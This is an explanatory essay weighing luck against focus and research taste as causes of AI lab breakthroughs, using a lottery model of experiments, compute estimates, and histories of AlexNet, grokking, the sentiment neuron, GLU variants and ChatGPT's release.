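# Luck or focus: what explains breakthroughs at AI labs

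## What the dispute is about, and the argument from compute

An AI lab is an organisation, or a division of a larger company, that develops artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numerical settings. In a process called training, a computer adjusts these settings little by little until the program does well on a large body of examples. The best-known labs are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also run large labs, and DeepSeek is the most famous of several in China. People in the field use "the frontier" to mean the most capable models at a given date and the labs that make them.

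Most AI research yields routine improvements, but occasionally a lab produces a breakthrough, a result that later work across the field builds on. People disagree about why breakthroughs happen at one lab rather than another. Some think research is close to a lottery, so the labs that make the most attempts tend to produce the most breakthroughs. Others credit focus, which means putting a lab's people and machines behind a few chosen directions instead of spreading them over many projects. They also credit the researchers who choose those directions well. The answer matters for predicting, for instance, how much the field would slow down if two or three leading labs closed.

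Everything a lab does depends on compute, the computing power used to train models and run experiments. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes compute as a lab's chips, data centres and electricity, and lists three uses for it: serving customers, which the industry calls inference; research that makes models more capable; and research that makes them safer. All three use the same chips, so a lab with a popular product has fewer left for experiments.

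A training run is one complete attempt to train a model of any size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, separates the final training run, which produces the version a lab releases, from the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it. The experiments cost far more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on testing ideas at various sizes, generating training data and training models that were never released. Since most spending on research compute goes on experiments, an argument about luck in research can start from compute. But compute spending doesn't measure how much a lab learns from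 each experiment. A trick that helps a small model often does nothing for a large one. Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them.

### Four kinds of luck

The word "luck" covers four different things in this dispute, and evidence about one of them is often no evidence at all about another.

The simplest kind of luck is outcome luck. Two equally able teams run equally sensible experiments, but only one experiment works, and nobody could have predicted which. People who compare research to a lottery usually mean this kind of luck.

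Timing luck decides which of several groups working toward the same result gets there first. The standard example is Alexander Graham Bell, who reached the patent office before rivals who had also been working on a telephone. Such luck can determine who gets credit for a breakthrough while hardly changing when the world gets it. *Distributional Competition* (2026) illustrates this with a model of patent races in which each firm chooses how to spread its chances of success over time, including some chance of never succeeding. The winner collects the whole prize, but society gains only the time between the winner's success and when another firm would have succeeded.

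Another kind of luck is circumstantial. Researchers who had spent years on neural networks, the family of models behind today's AI, benefited enormously when chips built for video game graphics turned out to suit their work. They had done nothing to bring that about, and ten years earlier, computers would have been too slow to show the value of the same ideas.

A lucky bet is the hardest kind of luck to recognise. A lab commits to a direction on incomplete evidence, and the direction turns out to be right. One example is scaling, which means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and compute. Suppose ten labs each commit fully to a different direction and only one works. The successful lab will look visionary afterwards, whether or not anybody there knew more than the rest. A historian who studies only that lab and credits its success to determination and unity falls into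 survivorship bias, because the nine forgotten labs may have been just as determined and united.

### Vision or hardware

In December 2023 someone argued online that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic should close, because nobody knew how to make very powerful AI safe. The obvious objection is that other labs would take their place, and the discussion soon turned to where breakthroughs come from.

One participant thought the objection weak, arguing that the three labs were founded by people who believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) and set out to build it when the topic was slightly disreputable and promised no early profit. In this participant's view, a serious attempt needs talented people, billions in funding, leaders with a vision, and the ability to organise a large group around an idea that sounds far-fetched, all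 in the same place, as in the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The participant cited Meta as a rich company without the vision, since it had not matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, despite its resources. If the leading labs closed, the participant argued, other businesses would move towards AGI less directly and might take a few decades longer.

An anonymous opponent saw this as a version of the old story of the lone innovator, with a company in the inventor's role, and proposed checking whether each major invention credited to one person was also reached independently, in essentially the same form, by others only a little later. The opponent claimed to have found such people in every case, including the telephone. In AI, the opponent argued, progress came from large clusters of chips working in parallel, and the most impressive results came from the most powerful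 machines anyone could build. As long as factories ship more chips every year and the potential reward is large enough for many people to see it, somebody will make the breakthrough. The opponent said that competitive electric cars likewise followed from the falling price of batteries and would have come without the founders of Tesla.

Neither side's example is strong evidence. Many people had the money to develop a telephone a little later, but very few organisations have the money to develop a frontier model a little later, so the history of cheap inventions is a doubtful guide to the delay. Meta was a single company, and its disappointing results up to 2023 could have had many causes.

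The advocate of vision granted that building AGI would mean trying many designs and would depend partly on luck. A group without a clear idea of the goal would need many more tries and would find them discouraging, but it would get there eventually. Mathematics seemed to work this way too, based on a preliminary observation that the chance of solving an open conjecture stays about the same from year to year. The opponent granted that mediocre developers with plenty of chips would probably not be first. The two compromised on the view that the first to build AGI will be the group with the highest product of how much compute it has and how well it knows what it is doing, so a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When asked whether decades of delay were likely, the advocate of vision admitted to being not at all sure.

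### The lottery model

Another argument, called here the argument from compute, is that direction and skill, not luck, decide who makes breakthroughs. If luck decided it, the labs with the most compute and staff would make most of the breakthroughs, because they can run the most experiments. Yet large labs have repeatedly trailed smaller ones. The usual example is Google, which has its own chips, its own data centres and more money than any start-up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, written while xAI was handing one of its own data centres over to Anthropic, called Google the most surprising failure among the companies that had not kept pace with the front-runners.

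Testing the argument requires luck in a pure form. The lottery model supplies it, by assuming that every experiment has the same small, independent chance of producing a breakthrough, whoever runs it. Write p for that chance. One experiment fails with probability 1 − p, and n experiments all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one success in n experiments = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each experiment independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a breakthrough, a hundred experiments give a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one, and a thousand give a 63 per cent chance.

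The argument from compute concerns who succeeds next. Suppose lab i runs nᵢ experiments a month. Each experiment in the world is as likely as any other to be the next success, so

chance that lab i is next to succeed = nᵢ ÷ (sum of n over all labs)

which is just the lab's share of all experiments. The chance p has dropped out. It makes no difference to the argument how rare breakthroughs are, only how the labs divide the experiments among themselves.

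Economists derived the same formulas from models of patent races. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces this literature to Loury (1979) and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In their models, each firm succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average the more the firm invests. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a firm that invests x has a success rate ρ(x). Its chance of a discovery by time t is then 1 − e^(−ρ(x)t), the continuous form of the first formula above. Its chance of discovering first is its own rate divided by the sum of all firms' rates.

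If breakthroughs are a lottery and a large lab runs ten experiments for every one at its only rival, the small lab comes first 1 time in 11. The probability that it comes first three times in a row is (1/11)³, or 1 in 1,331, so three straight wins would be good reason to doubt the lottery.

To let skill in, give each lab its own success rate per experiment, aᵢ. The formula becomes

chance that lab i is next to succeed = aᵢnᵢ ÷ (sum of a × n over all labs)

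A small lab with a tenth of the experiments and ten times the success rate now has the same odds of winning as its large rival. This is an exact version of the 2023 compromise, except that the lab with the highest product of compute and direction now has only the best odds of winning, not a guaranteed win. The number aᵢ includes everything that makes one lab's experiments worth more than another's, such as research taste, a good overall direction and concentrated effort. A record of wins alone is not enough to separate these factors.

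The same formula clarifies the dispute about closing labs. The world's expected wait for the next breakthrough is one divided by the sum of all the products aᵢnᵢ. If the labs that close supply half of that sum, the wait doubles; if they supply nine tenths, it grows tenfold. The advocate of vision believed in effect that a is very low everywhere outside the leading labs, while the opponent believed that a differs little between labs and that n keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, hardware alone would make up for a tenfold loss in a little over two years. This assumes that the remaining labs would turn the added compute into experiments of the same quality as before, which is what the two sides dispute.

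With more labs in the race, upsets become much less surprising. Keep the large lab at ten experiments a month and put ten small labs beside it, with one experiment each. The small labs together now run half of all experiments, so some small lab comes first half the time, without any skill whatever. Compare this with a world in which one of the ten small labs, and nobody knows beforehand which, has ten times the normal success rate:

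| What an observer sees | Chance if all is luck | Chance if one small lab is ten times better | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some small lab comes first, once | 50% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Small labs come first three times running, the same one or different ones | 12.5% | 28% | 2.2 |
| The same small lab comes first three times running | 0.125% | 4.1% | 33 |

The ratio measures how far each observation should move someone who started out undecided. A single upset should barely move them, and even three in a row by different small labs should move them only a little. Three wins by the same lab are strong evidence that something other than the lottery is involved.

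The last row is easy to misread because the lottery's odds of 1 in 8,000 apply only to a lab named in advance. In practice, people notice the winner first and marvel at the odds afterwards. Since any of ten labs could have had the streak, the right figure is ten times larger, 1 in 800. The correction grows with the number of small labs that nobody remembers.

### What else the argument assumes

The argument from compute assumes that companies use the compute they own for research, that experiments are independent of one another, that the lab which makes a discovery also exploits it, and that rivals cannot copy the discovery.

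The amount of compute a company owns is a poor guide to how much its AI lab can use for research. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equal to some five million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Much of that served Google's cloud customers or the systems that choose what appears in people's feeds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put Google DeepMind's own use at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI, which owns very little hardware and rents the rest, used about 1.7 million, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. If the lottery compares OpenAI's chips with everything Google owned, OpenAI comes first 26 per cent of the time. If it counts only what DeepMind used, OpenAI comes first 52 per cent of the time. Anthropic would beat OpenAI in a two-way race 41 per cent of the time.

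Compute in use still overstates a lab's number of lottery tickets, because Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's went to serving customers in 2025. Under the lottery model, Google should have led most of the time if tickets depend on how much compute a company owns, but a large company can trail for years if they depend only on research compute.

A lab's chances of success also may not rise in proportion to its research compute. *Optimal Sequential Contests* lets a firm's success rate rise more slowly the more it invests, and Gan assumes that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. If the same square-root rule held for breakthroughs, a lab with a tenth of its only rival's compute would come first 24 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent, and its chance of coming first three times in a row would be 1 in 72 instead of 1 in 1,331. Gan picked the rule for an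 illustrative scenario and did not estimate it from data. Still, a modest and quite plausible change in one assumption makes a small lab's streak much less surprising.

The lottery model's most important unnoticed assumption is probably that experiments are independent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI companies had all locked on to the same goal, self-improving AI, because "there are fewer ideas than companies". Sutskever was talking about goals, but if the remark also holds for experiments, a lab that runs a thousand variants of one idea has closer to one lottery ticket than a thousand, and its size helps less than the model implies.

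If experiments were independent, discoveries would be scattered over time, and two labs would rarely make the same one at about the same time. Experiments that depend on shared ideas and hardware would produce simultaneous discovery, in which two or more groups separately reach the same result at about the same time, typically soon after a new chip or published paper has made it feasible.

A streak is also weaker evidence of insight when the wins depend on one another. In the earlier example, ten labs each bet on a different direction and one direction is right. If that direction yields three breakthroughs, a lab with no special insight has a 1 in 10 chance of making all three. If each breakthrough were instead a separate fair draw among the ten labs, its chance would be 1 in 1,000. Repeated wins by one lab count heavily against outcome luck, as the table indicates, but they count against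 a lucky bet only when they come from separate decisions, because three wins from one good guess are a single piece of evidence.

The argument from compute also tends to conflate finding a result with leading the field with it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) holds that many of the most notable innovations have come from the organisations with the most compute. Its examples, each developed by OpenAI or Google, are modern language models built on the transformer (the network design behind most current chatbots), scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute) and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If Epoch AI is right, the claim that large labs have trailed applies to products and may well be false for discoveries.

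Much depends on whether OpenAI counts as compute-rich, though. Epoch AI puts it in that group, where it belonged by 2026, but people who argue from compute usually treat it as the small lab compared with Google. Epoch AI also concedes in a note that the innovations may not have required much compute.

If labs always exploited their own discoveries, the same labs would make the breakthroughs and lead the field. Where the discoverers and leaders differ, a large lab may have had its fair share of successful experiments but done too little with them. That would be a failure of management or nerve, and would support focus as an explanation of who builds on a breakthrough rather than who makes one.

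Copying also weakens the link between discovery and leadership. In the extreme case of Gan's model, every lab publishes its findings at once, so all labs work from one shared frontier and none can get ahead, whatever its luck or skill. Real labs keep findings secret, but not for long. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team with little public information came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs followed within months, some of them using several times less training compute.

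The ranking of labs would show who had found what if rivals could not copy breakthroughs, because each one would give its finder a lasting lead. But if rivals can copy within months, leads are short, many labs stay close behind the best one, and a small lab can nearly catch up without discovering anything. Its position near the front would then be no evidence against the lottery. Copying can only help a poor lab so much, however. Even if it learned the whole recipe on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, as Epoch AI points out, while the leader moved on. Large labs also read the small ones' papers.

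## AlexNet, 2012: three researchers and two graphics cards

One of the best-known wins by a small team came in the autumn of 2012, in a contest in recognising photographs. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students there, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever (later of OpenAI), entered a program that became known as AlexNet. It beat every rival by a wide margin, and within a year or two most researchers in computer vision had switched to the team's method.

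The contest used ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then tested them on 150,000 new ones. A program got five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3 per cent. The runner-up, which used hand-designed image features, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent.

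AlexNet was a convolutional network, which passes small filters across a picture to detect the same pattern anywhere in it. It had five layers of filters, three layers that combined their results, and 60 million parameters, or numerical settings. Krizhevsky used two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a type made for video games, and one training run took five to six days. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so each held half, and the halves exchanged data only at certain layers. To speed up training, the team used artificial neurons that output zero for any negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. In one test, a small network of this kind learned six times faster than one with traditional neurons. The team also switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at every training step. This technique, called dropout, kept the network from simply memorising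 its examples.

The winning score slightly overstates how well a single network performed. It came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. A single network trained only on the contest's own pictures still had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

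### Google's 16,000 processor cores

Google trained a much larger network at about the same time. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-day run on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) estimates that a graphics card made its networks 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code on a standard computer. If the same speedup held for AlexNet, Google's run used roughly 40 to 100 times as much compute as one of Krizhevsky's.

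The two teams were working on different problems, though. Google's researchers wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled pictures, and they found that it could. They trained the network to encode and then reconstruct ten million frames from YouTube videos, then searched it for neurons that responded to faces. The best one distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies.

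The only task both teams tried was sorting ImageNet pictures into about 10,000 categories. Google's network, after further training on labelled pictures, named the right category 19.2 per cent of the time. A version of AlexNet managed 32.6 per cent on the same collection, although the teams divided the pictures between training and testing differently. Part of the gap may come from the design. AlexNet applied the same filters all over the picture, whereas Google's network learned separate filters for each location, partly because that seemed closer to how the brain works, and so needed a billion parameters. Google lost despite having the bigger machine, but only the Toronto team had built its network for this task. The result is therefore weak evidence against the lottery model, which concerns labs competing for the same prize.

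Google's choice of hardware is better evidence of the value of resources. According to Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Andrew Ng, who co-wrote the Google paper, had already shown with his students that graphics cards could greatly speed up neural network training. The Google team used ordinary processors anyway, perhaps because the company had so many of them. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards, according to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020).

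### What the team chose and what others supplied

AlexNet needed neural networks, fast chips and many labelled pictures. The Toronto group had chosen to work on neural networks, and other people supplied the chips and pictures for their own reasons.

Hinton had believed in neural networks since the 1970s, through long periods when few others did. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* that neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, while groups in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano kept developing them. In a later prologue to their paper, the AlexNet team recalled that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks.

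Conviction alone had not been enough. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that LeCun's networks of the 1990s were similar in design to AlexNet. But the network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. In the early 1990s, no chip could have trained a network the size of AlexNet, and nobody had enough labelled pictures.

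The pictures came from Fei-Fei Li, who began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007 and was hardly thinking about neural networks. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Li and a student calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label everything. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. Li then started the contest to attract attention, but the winners in 2010 and 2011 barely improved on existing methods, and she began to wonder whether the project had failed. The AlexNet team later called her dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

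Hansen Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history published by the Computer History Museum, credits Sutskever with the idea for AlexNet. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written fast code for training convolutional networks on graphics cards. He extended it to use two cards at once and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton told Hsu that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and that he himself got the Nobel Prize.

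At five to six days per run, one such computer could complete about 70 full runs in a year, so in the lottery model Krizhevsky held very few tickets. Either the problem had become easy for anyone who tried this approach, or he was unusually good at choosing what to try next. Work in Switzerland suggests that both were partly true.

### The group in Lugano

Cireşan and colleagues, at a research institute near Lugano, used much the same method before AlexNet. In a paper of February 2012, they described convolutional networks with six to ten layers, which they trained on labelled examples using game graphics cards. After 37 hours of training on four cards, their program had an error rate of 0.54 per cent on a traffic-sign recognition test, half the human rate.

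Schmidhuber writes in *2011: DanNet Triggers Deep CNN Revolution* (2021) that his group's networks won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012. The contests covered Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation (dividing a picture into its parts) and the detection of objects in large images, according to *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber presents AlexNet as another example of the type of network that his team had introduced in 2011.

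The Toronto team knew the Lugano group's work, so this was not quite simultaneous discovery. The AlexNet paper cites that work and calls its own two-card layout "somewhat similar" to it. Other researchers had also used graphics cards, and Hooker lists neural network experiments on them going back to 2004.

Hsu says the earlier wins did not change computer vision because they involved smaller datasets. But the Lugano group had trained on about 939,000 images of Chinese characters, not far short of the contest's 1.2 million pictures. Those images were much simpler, though, at 48 by 48 pixels without colour. AlexNet took in colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 65 times as many numbers per image. Koch and Peterson instead stress that AlexNet was the first such network to beat other methods by a wide margin in a high-profile contest.

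Outcome luck probably mattered little. When Cireşan and colleagues trained one network on a set of small photographs four times, from different random starting points, its error rate stayed between 15.6 and 16.1 per cent. This suggests that a team with a good design could expect it to work again. AlexNet's lead of eleven percentage points was also far larger than a variation of half a point.

The timing of AlexNet's win depended largely on circumstances. Li released ImageNet in 2009 and held the first contest in 2010, so such a win could hardly have come much earlier. Without the Toronto team, a similar win would probably have come within another year or two, because the Lugano group had a similar method and Google's network had already beaten the best published results on ImageNet by the end of 2011.

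Luck explains less about why this team won. The Lugano group had the method and the graphics cards but entered other contests, while Sutskever picked the one that computer vision researchers would find hardest to dismiss. That looks like research taste, but it was also a bet, since two disappointing contests had given little sign that more data would help. The team also misjudged unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled data. It expected the technique to help and left it out only to keep its experiments simple, although Cireşan and colleagues had already argued that a network with enough labelled data did not need it.

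### The hardware lottery

Hooker attributes much more to circumstance. She says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A whole family of ideas wins or loses together in this lottery, whoever works on them, whereas the draws in the lottery model are separate.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept them widely. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which breaks down into many small calculations that a chip can do at the same time. An ordinary processor works through instructions in sequence and fetches its data through a single narrow channel. A graphics card does many simple calculations at once, because games draw many parts of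 a picture at once. Researchers knew in the 1980s that they needed machines of this kind, and some built them, but there were too few customers to pay for the chips. Video games later supplied the customers, which she calls a "hardware fluke".

Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether a losing idea would have won on different hardware. The capsule network, an alternative design for recognising images, is a suggestive case because it runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics cards. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that such a lottery can speed up progress, as it did after AlexNet, by concentrating effort on an approach that already works. But the field may then neglect ideas that might prove better in the long run.

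The main objection to Hooker is that a good fit between an idea and a chip is useless until somebody notices it. Any computer vision group could have entered the contest, and the two cards cost about $1,000 in total. Luck that every contestant shared can't explain why Toronto won rather than another neural network group, but it can explain why researchers who had chosen neural networks overtook those who had chosen other methods, which, according to Koch and Peterson, could not make as much use of graphics cards or large datasets. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can even design methods for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available.

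Even Nvidia, which made the cards, found it hard to see how well they suited neural networks. In 2006 it announced CUDA, software that let scientists use its chips for more than graphics. Stephen Witt, the biographer of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, said in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026) that the company drew up a long list of possible uses, such as weather forecasting and oil prospecting, with computer vision near the bottom. According to Understanding AI, Hinton wrote to Nvidia in 2009 to ask for a free card, saying he had just told a thousand researchers to buy them, but Nvidia refused. Downloads of CUDA peaked that year and then fell for three years.

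AlexNet did not immediately convince everyone at Nvidia. Early in 2013 an Nvidia engineer, Bryan Catanzaro, showed the company's software team a prototype library for training neural networks faster, and the team criticized it harshly, according to Air Mail. Huang told Fortune (2024) that AlexNet led the company to ask what such programs would mean for the future of computing, so even he places the insight after the result.

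Witt mostly rejects the idea that Nvidia just got lucky. Huang was spending more than a billion dollars a year hoping to open up a new branch of science, without knowing which one. The bet was determined but spread over many possible uses, so it is poor evidence for the value of focusing on one.

Witt also argues that outsiders found the winning use because a home-made supercomputer built from game cards appealed mainly to researchers on the fringe. Well-funded scientists could get time on a conventional one. If he is right, a lack of money helped push the Toronto group towards the right hardware, while Google's large supply of ordinary processors may have steered it away. Small teams can no longer count on that advantage. By 2026 a leading AI chip cost more than $30,000, and Fortune (2026) found that such chips were scarce even inside Nvidia, where Catanzaro now leads a research group.

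## Discoveries nobody planned: the sentiment neuron, grokking and ChatGPT

The AlexNet team won the contest it had set out to win, but in several later cases researchers found something valuable while looking for something else, or released a product that was far more successful than they expected. These cases are the best evidence that luck matters in AI research.

### A neuron for praise and complaint

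In 2017, networks that had learned from unlabelled text were still worse at judging whether a sentence was favourable than networks trained on labelled examples. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) suspected that earlier researchers had used models that were too small and the wrong kind of text. A network trained only on novels, for example, learns little about how customers complain. The three OpenAI researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next character. The network summarises the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units or neurons, which it updates as it processes more text. Training took a month on four graphics cards.

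The team then used labelled examples to train a simple classifier, which judged a text from those 4,096 numbers alone. It was right 91.8 per cent of the time on a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The previous record, 90.2 per cent, came from a combination of 30 models.

Up to this point the experiment had gone roughly as hoped. The surprise came when the team penalised the classifier for relying on many units. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the classifier used very few of them, then found that a single unit held almost all the information about sentiment. Using that unit alone gave 92.3 per cent accuracy on IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.9 per cent using all 4,096. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network generated text full of praise, and at a negative value it generated mostly complaints.

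The discovery was less accidental than it sounds, because the team was studying sentiment and had picked the reviews for that reason. Other researchers had already found units that tracked whether text was inside a quotation, and Radford and colleagues thought theirs might be the same thing on a larger scale. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le (lead author on Google's face-detecting network) had proposed training a network first to predict text and then on labelled examples. Dai and Le's method slightly outperformed the single unit on the IMDB reviews.

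The results were also mixed. On reviews of local businesses, using thousands of times more labelled data improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and the network did badly on sentences describing pictures. OpenAI still concluded that training large networks on large amounts of data to predict what comes next might be a good general way to make them learn. The GPT models followed from that idea. In 2023 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, traced ChatGPT back to the work on Amazon reviews, according to *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (Yao, 2023).

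### A run left on too long

Grokking was more of an accident. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied how small networks learn arithmetic on a clock face with 97 numbers, where 90 plus 10 makes 3. For an operation such as addition, multiplication or division, they made a table of every possible result, trained a network on some of the entries and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network started with no information that 5 comes after 4.

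In the best-known example, the team trained a network on half of the division table. Within 1,000 training steps it got nearly all of those entries right but did no better than chance on the other half, because it had memorised the answers. Researchers normally give up on a run at this point. But after about 100,000 steps the network began to get unseen entries right, and by about a million it got almost all of them right. The team called this late jump "grokking", a science-fiction writer's word for complete understanding.

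Two accounts agree that researchers discovered grokking because of a forgotten run, though they differ on who forgot what. "And then one day, we got lucky," Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference in 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024). "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." A colleague had gone on holiday without stopping a run, and automatic tests alerted the others to the result. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days instead of hours and returned to find that the experiments had worked.

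It also mattered which run the team forgot. The delay appears mainly when the training set is barely large enough for the network to learn the general rule. With more data, the network improves on seen and unseen entries roughly together, so there is no delay to notice. On some harder formulas, the networks learned no general rule within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table, so a forgotten run on one of those might have shown nothing.

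On the other hand, the network was tiny and the experiment needed only one graphics card, so many groups could have made the same mistake. Within the year, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had reported grokking on images, language and molecules, along with a way to remove it from the arithmetic tasks. The effect was so easy to reproduce that somebody else would probably have stumbled on it before long. Outsiders also did much of the work of explaining it. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a similar network and found that it added numbers using sines and cosines. So far, research on grokking has been more useful for understanding how networks learn than for building better ones.

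### Eight versions of a layer

Much of the field's progress has come from trying things, and Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, has been unusually frank about it. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested changes to one of the transformer's standard layers. The usual version multiplies its input by a table of numbers, puts each result through a simple function, and multiplies by a second table. A gated version computes two sets of results from the same input and multiplies them together one by one, so that one set works like volume controls on the other.

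Shazeer compared eight versions, three without gates and five with them. Gated layers need a third table of weights, so he made them narrower to keep the model's size and compute the same. He trained each version once at full length and four more times for an eighth as long, to see how much the results varied by chance. At the speed he reports, the training took about eleven days on one cluster of 32 Google chip cores, not counting later tests on language tasks.

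The standard layer finished with an average prediction error of 1.677, and the best gated one with 1.633. In short runs the gap was 0.055, well above the variation between runs of the same design, which was typically 0.01 or less. Shazeer offered no explanation, writing, "We attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence."

Shazeer's joke is about why gates work, but he had a good reason to try them, since other researchers had introduced gated layers four years earlier. All five gated versions beat all three ungated ones, which would happen only 1 time in 56 if the order were random. A researcher who picks the right family of designs can therefore find several that succeed.

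*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes. The best gated layer again reduced the error, while several other kinds of change made no difference or made the model worse. By 2024 one of Shazeer's versions, SwiGLU, was the most widely used in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024).

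### ChatGPT surprises its makers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", partly to collect feedback. The underlying model had been available for months. Andrew Mayne, who worked at the company, recalled in a podcast published by OpenAI (2025) that its test scores were much the same as before and that the main new feature was a chat window. Liam Fedus, one of the scientists involved, says in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the team did not want to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance".

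That autumn, OpenAI's leaders had decided to shelve ChatGPT and concentrate on specialised tools. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). They changed their minds in November, after the specialised tools had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a wave of interest in AI. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, remembers that Ilya Sutskever put ten hard questions to the model the night before the release and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

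Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), but the number passed a million within five days. Nick Turley, who runs the product, thought on the first day that the dashboard must be broken. The team realized only afterwards that early testing had hinted at this popularity. About a tenth of the early testers used the chatbot every day, Fedus told The Verge (2024), and two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

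ChatGPT's success is strong evidence of outcome luck, though the luck was in what the public wanted rather than in research. The people who knew the model best underestimated demand in its first week at least tenfold. The success is also hard to credit to focus, because OpenAI's leaders had ranked the chatbot below their other product ideas. If they had kept to the direction they chose that autumn, they would not have released it when they did.

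### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman draw a general argument from surprises like these in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that an ambitious goal is many steps away and the early steps usually look nothing like it, so anyone who judges each step by its resemblance to the goal will discard the ones that lead there. They recommend collecting whatever seems interesting instead, since nobody can tell in advance what it will make possible. Predicting the next letter of an Amazon review fits their description of an early step fairly well, because it led towards ChatGPT but looked nothing like it.

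The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by calculating a brightness for every point. A visitor picked a favourite from a page of 15, the program made slightly altered copies, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. Stanley once bred a car from another visitor's alien. He told his university, UCF (2015), that he was preoccupied by the fact that he "was not trying to breed a car".

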